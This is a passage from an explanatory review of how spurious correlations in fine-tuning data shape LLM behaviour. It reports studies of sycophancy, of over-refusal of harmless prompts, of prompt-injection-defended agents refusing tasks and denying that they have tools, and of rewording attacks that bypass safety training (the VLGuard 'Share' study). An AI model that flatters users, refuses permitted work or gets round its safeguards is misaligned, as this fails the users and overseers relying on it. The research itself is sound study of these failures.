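|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Across all three models and three measures, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. But some of the sycophancy was already present before SFT, and SFT reduced Tülu 3's tendency to abandon correct answers. To look for a source in the data, Yang, Zehr and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations associated with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four datasets that activated it most strongly were SFT datasets. This is only a correlation,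 and the highest-scoring datasets also contained many cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the measure may partly reflect tone.

These results suggest that coconot had a narrower effect than its developers intended, which was to make the model less sycophantic. The model denies Franklin's invention, but it agrees with users' stated opinions 93.5% of the time. Whether it disagrees seems to depend at least partly on what the prompt looks like.

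Larger models have the same problem. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all used the same SFT data, and all three learned the correlations that Murray and colleagues tested. The smallest followed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

### Broad mixtures with little overlap

Tülu 3's mixture was diverse by the usual standards. *CausalMix* (2026) counts 939,344 examples from 19 source datasets, covering seven domains that include general chat, maths, coding, safety and many languages. Yet formal wording was concentrated in the coding data. Adding a twentieth dataset would weaken this correlation, or any other, only if its prompts contained the same cue but called for a different response. It might also introduce new cues.

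Spreading a known cue across datasets can take little work. If the other maths sets were ten times as large as NuminaMath, putting LaTeX in 2.3% of their prompts, instead of 0.07%, would cut NuminaMath's share of the LaTeX prompts from 97% to 50%. A program could add the formatting to existing problems. The model could still associate LaTeX with sympy to some extent, but half of the LaTeX prompts in its training data would call for another kind of solution.

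Finding the cue is harder, because it may only become visible when the datasets are combined. Someone checking NuminaMath alone would have no reason to question LaTeX in 23% of its prompts, since LaTeX is a normal way to write mathematics. LaTeX became a cue for sympy because it was very rare in the other maths sets.

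## Safety training that ties refusal to surface features

Safety data usually enters the training mixture as a separate set in which every prompt is harmful and every response is a refusal. Wording that distinguishes those prompts can become a cue for refusing, much as LaTeX became a cue for sympy. The model then refuses harmless requests that contain the cue, which may explain some of the needless refusals that the automated audit found in commercial models. It also answers harmful requests that lack the cue. Users notice needless refusals quickly, but the harmful answers can go unnoticed if the harmful requests in safety tests are worded like those in the training data.

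### How harmless wording becomes a cue

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a user who asks for help with a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is harmful, but the training example also pairs the refusal with the harmless phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". They had a language model rewrite harmful training prompts to remove only the harm, then tested the rewrites on an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refuses very little. It refused 3.6% of them before safety training and all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone. When harmless prompts with helpful answers made up most of the loss, it still refused 71.4%. It refused fewer of the looser rewrites, which could drop any detail of the original (45.4%), so refusal spread more to prompts that closely resembled the harmful ones.

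Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe this spread in terms of training updates. If the model learns to refuse a harmful prompt x, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how far a weight update for one prompt also moves the output for the other. In their measurements, K between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes was high before fine-tuning and stayed high throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to refuse without teaching it to separate the two. The samples were small, with 25 prompts of each kind, and the analysis covers only the first token of the response.

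### Opening words in an image-and-text dataset

The cue can be as small as the first word of a question. *Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) studied LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images and text, after fine-tuning on the safety dataset VLGuard. One common question word opened more than 80% of VLGuard's harmless prompts. "Share" opened many harmful prompts and no harmless ones, though neither word has much to do with whether a request is dangerous.

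They reworded harmful test prompts to begin with the word typical of harmless ones, and harmless prompts to begin with "Share". The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model before and after rewording. "Mixed" means the safety data was part of a larger fine-tuning set, and "post-hoc" means it was used after fine-tuning. The last two rows are unlearning methods.

| Training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused |
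|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.3% → 90.3% | 0.4% → 0.4% |
| SFT, mixed | 0.2% → 55.0% | 4.5% → 91.8% |
| SFT, post-hoc | 0.2% → 46.8% | 2.7% → 90.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% → 12.9% | 2.5% → 11.7% |
| RMU | 1.3% → 10.2% | 1.3% → 7.6% |

Rewording an ordinary sentence increased unsafe answers ten times as much as a standard automated attack, which searches for text that weakens refusals. SFT looks almost perfect on the original prompts, and the automated attack would have confirmed that impression because it raised the mixed model's rate of unsafe answers only to 5.5%.

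The figures for harmful prompts somewhat overstate the effect of the word, because Chen and colleagues tried three rewordings of each prompt and counted a success if any of them worked. Even the model without safety training gave more unsafe answers under this rule. With a single rewording, the mixed model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.2% to 24.7%. But rewordings without the cue remained ineffective, so repetition and paraphrase can't explain the result. Masking "Share" in the prompt also made the model less likely to refuse, while masking the word typical of harmless prompts made it much more likely to refuse. The 13-billion-parameter version had the same weakness.

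Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data or knowledge from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. The two methods in the table are NPO, which trains the model away from its original behaviour on harmful examples, and RMU, which pushes the model's internal representations of those examples towards a random vector.

Neither method trains the model on VLGuard's refusals, and Chen and colleagues attribute the methods' better results to this. But the opening word still distinguishes the examples to unlearn from those to preserve, so the model can still use it as a shortcut, and both methods performed worse after rewording.

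RMU achieves safety mostly through irrelevant responses, which made up 94.0% of its replies to the original harmful prompts. Only 4.8% were refusals. This makes its low rate of needless refusals harder to interpret, because an irrelevant reply to a harmless "Share" prompt wouldn't count as a refusal. Accuracy on four ordinary image-question benchmarks fell by less than two points, so the model could at least still answer common questions about images.

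The one form of data cleaning in the comparison, filtering harmful image-text pairs out of LLaVA's earlier training data, left the rate of unsafe answers at 65.7%. The comparison did not include the more obvious remedy of rewriting VLGuard so that harmful and harmless prompts open with the same words.

### Agents that learn to avoid their tools

Some safety training targets prompt injection, an attack that places malicious instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model should do what its user asked and ignore the planted text. StruQ trains models to do this with supervised fine-tuning, and SecAlign uses DPO.

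Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested models with these defences as agents, which complete a task by calling tools over several steps. The agents had ten steps for each of 97 harmless tasks, such as finding a report in a folder. Meta SecAlign, in the last row, is Meta's own version of the method and uses the slightly newer Llama 3.1.

| Model | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
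| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Mistral 7B, no defence | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |

Models trained with StruQ mostly failed by producing malformed commands, while those trained with SecAlign refused, sometimes denying that they had access to files even though the instructions had just listed the file tools. Li and Zhao argue that the agent then retries and fails in the same way until its steps run out. This fits Mistral with SecAlign, which ran out of steps on 99% of tasks, but not Llama 3 with StruQ, which failed at the first step on 77% of tasks and still completed 80%. Training against injection doesn't have to make an agent much less capable, since Meta SecAlign completed only one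 percentage point fewer tasks than the undefended Llama 3.

Li and Zhao attribute all of these failures to shortcuts. Part of their evidence is that the failures begin at the first step, before the agent has read any outside text. This shows that training caused the damage, but it can't show that the models were reacting to suspicious words, since none had appeared yet. StruQ's malformed commands could equally come from a general loss of skill at using tools.

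Llama 3 with SecAlign refused 1 of 30 harmless technical documents that used words like "override" in ordinary contexts, but 14 of 31 that used such words in discussions of security. With StruQ it refused about 70% of both kinds. StruQ thus seems to have trained the model to refuse when these words appear in any context, and SecAlign when they appear in discussions of security.

They also report that defended models detected fewer attacks. On 289 difficult attacks, Llama 3's detection rate fell from 82.7% to 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign, and attacks without the usual telltale wording were especially likely to succeed. However, the researchers had chosen 160 of these attacks because an undefended model refused them and a defended one did not, so some of the fall results from how the attacks were selected. The same may be true of the template benchmark that sorted prompts by a model's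 earlier successes.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from the same group, better isolates one cue, the position of an instruction. In injection attacks, the malicious instruction usually comes after a legitimate one, so its position predicts the label. Li, Yu and colleagues put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. Llama 3 with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the undefended model. For Mistral with SecAlign, the rates were 1.1% and 89.6%. Some of this may be close to what the developers intended, because these defences are supposed to ignore instructions added to the original one, but a user who asks two questions would usually get only one answer.

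Individual words had much weaker effects on the fine-tuned models. On 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, Llama 3 refused 7.1% with no defense, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. The 40-to-50-point increases in refusal that Li and colleagues report come from separate filter programs that screen prompts before the model sees them.

### Learning to say "I don't know"

Refusal is also the right response when a model lacks the answer, and developers can teach it by pairing unanswerable questions with "I don't know". Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested how a spurious correlation interferes with this lesson. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and planted a link between surnames and attributes. With probability ρ, a person's attribute was the one assigned to their surname.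 Otherwise it was random. If an attribute has M possible values, a guess based on the surname is right with probability

ρ + (1 − ρ)/M

With 100 possible cities, for example, that would be 1% at ρ = 0 and about 90% at ρ = 0.9.

They trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on profiles of some of these people, then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about known people and to say "I don't know" about people who had not appeared in training. The known and unknown people in the test had similar names, so an unusual surname could not indicate whether a person was known.

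As ρ increased, the models said "I don't know" less often about unknown people and became less accurate about known ones. Larger models did no better. A likely reason is that when the surname predicts the answer, training puts less pressure on a model of any size to memorise individuals, and it needs those memories to tell known people from unknown ones. A billion parameters is small by current standards, so the experiment can't rule out an effect of scale in much larger models.

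Whether a guess from the surname counts as a mistake depends on the task. If new people follow the same pattern, the guess will usually be right at high ρ. Wang and colleagues treat it as an error because the model states as fact something it has only inferred. A confidence threshold wouldn't reliably catch such guesses, since methods that use a model's uncertainty to detect false answers became much less accurate as ρ rose.

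### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

The natural counterexample for needless refusals is a harmless prompt that shares the wording of a harmful one and is paired with a helpful answer. It serves the same purpose as the edited film reviews in sentiment classification. Several groups have tested such prompts, with quite different results.

Xue and colleagues had the most success. They fine-tuned the uncensored Llama 3 on refusals and either about 22,000 general prompts from Alpaca, a common instruction dataset, or 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful training prompts.

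| Test | Before safety training | With 22,000 general prompts | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful prompts not refused (SorryBench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched prompts greatly reduced needless refusals but also led to a few more harmful answers. They didn't bring refusals below the level before safety training, as Xue and colleagues say in their text. The comparison with general prompts may also be too favourable to the matched prompts, because a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems after training on 22,000 ordinary examples has probably not been trained well.

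In a second comparison, which avoids this problem, the harmless examples were of little use unless they stayed close to the harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the matched prompts with looser rewrites that could drop one detail, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%. With rewrites that could drop any number of details, they rose to 60.3%.

Lu and colleagues found a smaller benefit. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, with or without 250 harmless look-alikes from the XSTest test set. The table shows the average share of harmless prompts each model answered across four other test sets. The last column shows the results of using the look-alikes for a different purpose, in an extra stage before safety training.

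| Model | Refusals only | Look-alikes added | Extra contrastive stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.5% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.8% | 81.8% | 91.5% |

Adding look-alikes to the fine-tuning data made no difference on average for two of the three models. This may be because the look-alikes resembled harmful prompts in general, but not necessarily the ones the model was learning to refuse. The look-alikes came from XSTest, a set of handwritten questions with alarming words, whereas the harmful prompts came from an unrelated collection of conversations.

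The contrastive stage used the same 250 look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts to train the model to represent the two groups differently in its middle layers, which lowers K. Refusal training came afterward. Safety rates stayed about the same or improved compared with adding the look-alikes to the training data. But the extra stage lowered Llama 3's accuracy on one set of science questions from 45% to 39%.

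*STAR-1* (2025), a safety dataset for reasoning models, started from 1,000 harmful requests and added 915 harmless variants with a similar structure. Averaged over two models, the share of harmless prompts answered rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, and the safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

### Changing how the refusal is worded

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the same 256 harmful prompts and changed the responses. The original responses typically opened with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then gave reasons. Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each version, along with 1,024 ordinary examples, and measured how often it complied with harmful prompts and with harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, the latter drawn from two test sets.

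| Response to harmful training prompts | XSTest, harmless | OKTest, harmless | MaliciousInstruct, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| One of 15 refusals, then reasons | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the request | 80% | 72% | 5% |

A model trained only on reasons still declines to help with a bombing, but does so by explaining the danger. It has to write about the particular request from the first word, which may force it to use more of the prompt. The thank-you version suggests that the apology itself isn't the main problem. Any fixed opening lets the model commit to a response based only on the prompt's resemblance to the harmful set.

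Kim and Kim also planted a correlation directly by adding the stock refusal only where a harmful prompt contained a chosen word (about 51 examples) and using reasons alone for the other harmful prompts. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts about shooting, such as shooting a photo, fell from 88% to 72%. It stayed at 88% or above with each of the other four words. Compliance with harmless money questions fell from 60% to 36% when the word was "money", but it also fell to 42% with every other word, so most of that drop did not depend on the word chosen.

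## Choosing instruction data for diversity and for quality

Matched harmless prompts and reworded refusals help developers who already suspect a particular cue. More often, developers have no cue in mind and choose instruction data for its general diversity and quality. Two datasets from 2023 made this approach popular. LIMA combines 750 examples from online forums with 250 written for the dataset, with the aim of varied tasks and a uniform response style. For AlpaGasus, GPT-3.5 graded the 52,000 examples in Alpaca from 1 to 5, and only the 9,000 that scored at least 4.5 were kept. Both datasets are now mostly of historical interest. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) showed that a much cruder rule, choosing the longest responses, could beat them. AI judges preferred Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses to models trained on LIMA or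 on Alpaca's 1,000 top-graded examples.

### Fifty topics and one opening phrase

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, 20 on each of 50 topics. In every topic, four prompts are harmful and have refusals as their target responses. All 200 harmful prompts begin with "Can you", and none of the 800 harmless ones do.

This dataset has the maximum topic diversity for 50 topics, with an entropy of log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. The topic doesn't help predict whether to refuse, since the refusal rate is 20% in all of them, but the opening phrase predicts it perfectly. Knowing the phrase reduces the uncertainty about whether to refuse from 0.72 bits to zero. Doubling the number of topics would add one bit of topic entropy without changing either of those figures.

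A developer could remove the correlation without adding any topics by moving "Can you" from 160 harmful prompts to 160 harmless ones. The phrase would then open 40 harmful prompts and 160 harmless ones, so the model should refuse 20% of the prompts that begin with it, the same share as for prompts that don't.

### How QDIT trades quality against coverage

The evidence that practitioners cite for diversity comes from datasets where nobody has planted such a phrase. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, introduced a selection method called QDIT, short for Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning. It measures how well a selection A covers the full dataset V:

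d(A) = Σ_{v in V} max_{a in A} sim(a, v)

Here sim(a, v) is the similarity between two prompts, which the method calculates from vectors that represent their meaning. The sum is high if every prompt in the dataset has a close neighbour in the selection. QDIT builds the selection one example at a time, always adding the example a with the highest value of

f(a | A, α) = (1 − α) · d(a | A) + α · q(a)

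where d(a | A) is the increase in coverage from adding a, q(a) is its quality score, and α sets the balance. At α = 1 the method selects by quality alone, as AlpaGasus did, and at α = 0 by coverage alone. The quality scores came from ChatGPT for Alpaca, and for four other datasets from a reward model, which is a model trained on human preferences to score responses.

No selection method could fix the 1,000 prompts in the example, because none of them is a harmless request that begins with "Can you". QDIT might not help much even if the pool did contain a few. If the selection already includes "Explain how vaccines work", and "Can you explain how vaccines work?" has a similarity of 0.95 to it, adding the second prompt raises its own term in the sum by only 0.05, while adding a prompt whose closest selected neighbour has a similarity of 0.3 would raise its own term by 0.7. These similarities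 are invented, but any measure based on meaning will tend to score a reworded counterexample as a near-duplicate.

Bukharin and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples from each of five datasets, selecting the examples either by quality alone or with QDIT, usually at α = 0.7. QDIT raised the answers' average reward-model score by 1.5% more than quality alone did, and the average for each model's worst tenth of answers by 5.2% more. Scores for the best tenth hardly changed. The researchers concluded that diversity mainly improves worst-case performance.

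Their other measure supports this less clearly. They had the language model Claude 2 compare each model's answers with those of a model trained on all of Alpaca. To calculate the winning score, they subtracted losses from wins, divided the result by the number of comparisons, and added 1, so a score of 1 means the two models did equally well. The table shows the score for quality alone and then for QDIT. The lowest and highest tenths are the prompts on which answers received the lowest and highest reward scores.

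| Source of the examples | Lowest tenth | All prompts | Highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrachat | 1.175 → 1.280 | 1.224 → 1.226 | 1.303 → 1.293 |
| Mixed | 0.989 → 0.973 | 0.959 → 0.987 | 0.984 → 1.044 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 1.052 → 1.149 | 1.198 → 1.224 | 1.284 → 1.343 |
| Alpaca | 0.873 → 0.924 | 0.920 → 1.026 | 0.934 → 1.056 |
| Dolly | 0.681 → 0.742 | 0.710 → 0.739 | 0.746 → 0.872 |

On average, QDIT gained 0.06 on the lowest tenth and 0.07 on the highest, so in these comparisons diversity did not help more where the models were weakest.

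The worst tenth of answers also differs from the "worst group" in research on classifiers, where groups are defined by a feature and a label. A model that refused every "Can you" request would do terribly on its worst group, but its worst tenth would show this only if the test contained enough such requests. Bukharin and colleagues measured overall scores and did not test for any known shortcut. They explain their results in terms of coverage. For one test prompt, which asked for help with a short video, the closest example in the QDIT selection was a request for a short video about nutrition. The quality-only selection had nothing similar, and the model trained on it merely repeated the user's requirements.

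### Six ways to diversify a dataset

In a larger study, *From Macro to Micro* (AAAI 2026), Li, Li and colleagues compared several kinds of diversity. They collected 117,000 prompts from public datasets and had one large model write new responses to all of them, to even out the quality. They then trained hundreds of Llama models, mostly Llama-2-7B, on selections of 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 examples.

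The researchers controlled diversity at three levels. For topics, a program grouped texts by meaning into about 2,000 clusters, and the researchers varied how many clusters a selection drew on. For tags, a language model labelled each text with descriptions such as "Spelling and Grammar Check", and they varied the number of different tags. For tokens, they varied the number of distinct mid-frequency tokens, which occur 10 to 500 times. They applied each method to the prompts in some selections and to the responses in others.

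An AI judge then compared each trained model with one trained on 10,000 random examples, where a score of 50 meant the two were equal. The table shows how many points a line fitted to the scores rose from the least to the most diverse selection.

| What they diversified | 10,000 examples | 20,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt topics | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Prompt tags | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| Prompt tokens | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
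| Response topics | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Response tags | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Response tokens | 5.4 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

More varied tokens in the responses helped the models most, while more varied tokens in the prompts made them worse. More varied prompt topics, which are probably what most people mean by a diverse dataset, had a small effect.

Li and colleagues also checked which statistics of the 10,000-example selections predicted the scores. The average length of the responses was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, followed by the entropy of their tokens at 0.58. Two other common measures of diversity correlated negatively with the scores, at −0.47 for the share of distinct words in the responses and −0.44 for the average distance between their meanings. The share of distinct words tends to fall as texts get longer, so length may explain part of its negative correlation.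 Diversity can therefore predict better or worse performance in the same experiments, depending on how one measures it.

Because length was such a good predictor, the researchers repeated the token experiment with all responses close to 500 tokens long, and more varied responses still did better. The extended version of *From Macro to Micro* reports the same trend on two benchmarks that don't use an AI judge. This matters because the judge in the main experiments had also written the training responses and might have favoured its own style. The benefit of varied responses therefore seems real, though its cause is uncertain. When the researchers measured variety in words instead of the model's own tokens, they found no clear benefit.

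None of these scores measure reliance on a known shortcut, and the diversity measures couldn't detect one, because each describes either the prompts or the responses, whereas a spurious correlation is a relation between the two. Randomly shuffling the responses among the prompts would remove every link between them and make the dataset useless, but all six measures would stay the same. The coverage term in QDIT has the same limitation because it uses only the prompts.

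### Varying the feature that was fixed

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether diverse training data prevents a known shortcut. They fine-tuned models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always named the moves Up, Down, Left and Right. A model could therefore fit every training example either by looking up the correct move's name in the prompt or by ignoring the names in the prompt and always using these four words.

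At test time, they renamed the moves, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4. They also built a "fake" version of the game to measure the shortcut. In this version, the prompt specified numbers but only the old words worked, so a model could succeed only by ignoring the prompt.

For the more diverse training set, they replaced the four names with random words in every example and defined each word in the prompt. The table shows success rates for a Qwen model. "Reasoning" means the training responses included the steps leading to the move. The hardest puzzles had a larger grid and two boxes. The last row shows a model trained with reinforcement learning after brief SFT.

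| Training | Original names | Numbers | Random symbols | Fake version | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed names | 98% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 19% |
| Varied names | 91% | 89% | 84% | 0% | 9% |
| Fixed names, reasoning | 100% | 80% | 22% | 3% | 28% |
| Varied names, reasoning | 100% | 98% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 69% | 55% | 0% | 10% |

With fixed names, the model nearly always followed the shortcut, and varying the names eliminated this behavior. Training with reasoning steps also reduced it, but less reliably. A Llama model trained with fixed names and reasoning still succeeded in the fake version 32% of the time. Penalties that kept the fine-tuned model close to the original helped less than varied names did. The success rates are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best average across these same tests, excluding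 the fake version, but this can hardly explain a drop from 93% to 0%.

A model can stop following a shortcut and still lack the skill to use the right rule. Varied names didn't make the model better at Sokoban, and when it trained on them without reasoning steps, its success on the hardest puzzles fell from 19% to 9%. In an arithmetic card game, Llama had learned that the jack, queen and king were always worth 10. Training with varied values raised its success from 0% to 64% when these cards were worth 5, but only to 10% when they were worth 12. With reasoning steps as well, it reached 90% when they were worth 12.

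This kind of diversity worked because it varied the feature that the original data had held fixed, and did so independently of the correct move. Diversity can instead create a spurious correlation when the varied feature depends on the task. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes an experiment on a model that controls a robot from camera images. Raising the number of camera viewpoints in the training data from 2 to 10, while giving each task its own viewpoint, cut the model's out-of-distribution success to zero because the viewpoint now identified the task.

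A related analysis expresses the difference as a formula. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) considers a mixture of two sub-datasets in which a relevant feature u and an incidental feature v vary independently within each one. The strength of the link that mixing creates between u and v, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

(4 − C_overlap) / (C_diversity + 4 − C_overlap)

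where C_diversity measures the variety within the sub-datasets and C_overlap how far they share the same features. Both kinds of variety lower the limit, but only overlap can bring it to zero, as with sentence patterns, which stop identifying a subject area only when other areas share them.

### Wrong labels and messy text

Improving quality usually starts with correcting wrong responses, and there is good evidence that this helps. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that low-quality solutions in the training data broadly hurt performance outside the training domain, while verified reasoning consistently improved it. However, safety declined as reasoning improved, so training on correct responses can still have unwanted effects.

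Mistakes in the text matter much less than mistakes in the labels. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Li and Sen added three kinds of error to the training data of five models on four tasks. Wrong labels generally did the most harm, while grammatical and typing errors occasionally helped slightly. The table shows results from an April 2026 version of the study, which used three models and three tasks. The models were tested on clean data after training on data in which 40% of the examples contained errors. Sentiment scores are accuracy, and question-answering scores are F1, which measures how closely the words of the answer match those of the correct answer.

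| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong labels | Typing errors | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |

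The small differences may be due to chance. Llama-2's sentiment accuracy was higher with 30% of the labels wrong (95.1%) than with clean data, and its question-answering score was much lower with 30% of the answers wrong (52.2) than with 40% (73.9). The overall pattern is still clear, and it suggests that a developer with limited time should check whether the answers are correct before checking the spelling.

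The training method made little difference in the one comparison Li and Sen report. With 40% wrong labels, GPT-2 scored 75.5% on sentiment when all its weights were trained and 73.9% with LoRA. Yeachan Kim and colleagues had earlier found LoRA and similar methods generally more robust to wrong labels, which they attributed to the methods' limited capacity to memorise.

### Random errors and errors that follow a feature

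Li and Sen added their errors at random and measured task scores, so their study doesn't show how errors create shortcuts. Random errors don't create them. Suppose there are two labels, a fraction P of the examples with some feature truly have the first label, and random errors switch a fraction ε of all labels. The share of examples with the feature that carry the first label becomes

P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)P

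so its distance from one half shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. At an error rate of 10%, a feature that went with the first label 90% of the time now does so 82% of the time. A feature that was uninformative, at 50%, stays at 50%. Random errors weaken genuine and spurious correlations alike.

The same number of errors can have a very different effect if they correlate with a feature of the input. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 product reviews, half positive and half negative, with the same even split among the 200 that mention delivery. A careless annotator assumes that anyone who mentions delivery is complaining, and marks the 100 positive ones as negative. As before, 10% of all labels are wrong, but now every review that mentions delivery has a negative label, a rule that a model can learn perfectly.

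Real mistakes often depend on the content in this way. According to Li and Sen, Zhu and colleagues found in 2022 that BERT performed well with artificial label noise but substantially worse with realistic errors that depended on the example. A developer therefore learns little about shortcuts from an overall error rate, and would learn more by comparing error rates between examples with and without a suspected feature. Typing errors were harmless in Li and Sen's experiments, but they could also become a cue if most of them appeared in examples of one class.

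Correcting the 100 delivery reviews would remove that correlation completely, unlike the one in the "Can you" dataset, where every refusal is already correct.

### What quality scorers reward

Few developers can check every response by hand, so they often use a language model or a reward model to score them. These scorers have their own biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible. The scorers preferred the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the scorers' choices differed from those of the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases.

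Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested vague wording or technical jargon, but on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, because people liked lists too. AI judges chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Part of the cause seems to be a correlation in the scorers' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, human annotators chose the response structured as a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was. A reward model can learn from this to score lists higher, and the examples it selects can then teach the fine-tuned model the same preference.

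A filter that rewards correct responses can still create a new correlation if it also rewards something else. Suppose half of 1,000 responses are correct and, independently, half are long. A scorer gives one point for being correct and one for being long, and the filter keeps every response with at least one point. It discards the 250 short wrong responses and keeps the 250 long wrong ones. Before filtering, half of the responses were correct whatever their length. Afterwards, all the short responses are correct, but only half of the long ones are. The share of correct responses has risen from 50% to 67%, so the filter appears to have worked, but all the remaining errors are in long responses. If some kinds of prompt tend to get long responses, the errors will be concentrated in those prompts too.

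Some developers judge the quality of responses indirectly, keeping those to which the model they are about to train gives the highest average log-probability per token, on the theory that these suit it best. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) generated 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems and found that several filters of this kind had an unintended bias toward solutions with longer reasoning steps.

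The cause is simple arithmetic. The first token of a step is hard to predict, because the reasoning could go in many directions, while the later ones are easier. If the first token has a log-probability of f and the others average r, a step of n tokens averages

r + (f − r)/n

If the first token scores f = −6 and each later token scores r = −0.3, a 10-token step averages −0.87 and a 60-token step about −0.40. The longer step scores better, even though its tokens are no more predictable, because the first token's low score is averaged over 60 tokens instead of 10.

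Leaving the first tokens out of the average raised the trained models' accuracy by an average of 6.28% over the best existing filter of this kind. A statistical correction for the proportion of first tokens raised it by 9.08%. Wang and colleagues measured a known bias in the filter, but they measured only overall accuracy in the models trained on its selections. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured shortcuts in the scorers, but not in models fine-tuned on data the scorers had chosen.

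Length isn't always a spurious sign of quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes the preference for longer answers mainly to the extra information they contain. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had given most of Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses only 3.5 out of 5, well below the AlpaGasus threshold, so its scores can't simply have reflected length. When they asked people to compare answers while disregarding length, the model trained on the longest responses beat the one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time.

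A sensible correction would therefore reduce the reward for length without removing information that readers need. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances its reward models' training data by length and adds a length penalty to their loss, to keep the bias out of data selection. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead gave reward models counterexamples, pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature is labeled as worse. This reduced the average difference between the models' and people's preference rates from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, but the models still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of the pairs.

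## Filtering unwanted behaviour out of fine-tuning data

The AI judges that score responses for quality can also score them for an unwanted behaviour, so a developer can delete the examples that show it and train on the rest. This filtering assumes that a model learns the behaviour from the examples that visibly contain it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports that it often works surprisingly poorly, and investigates why.

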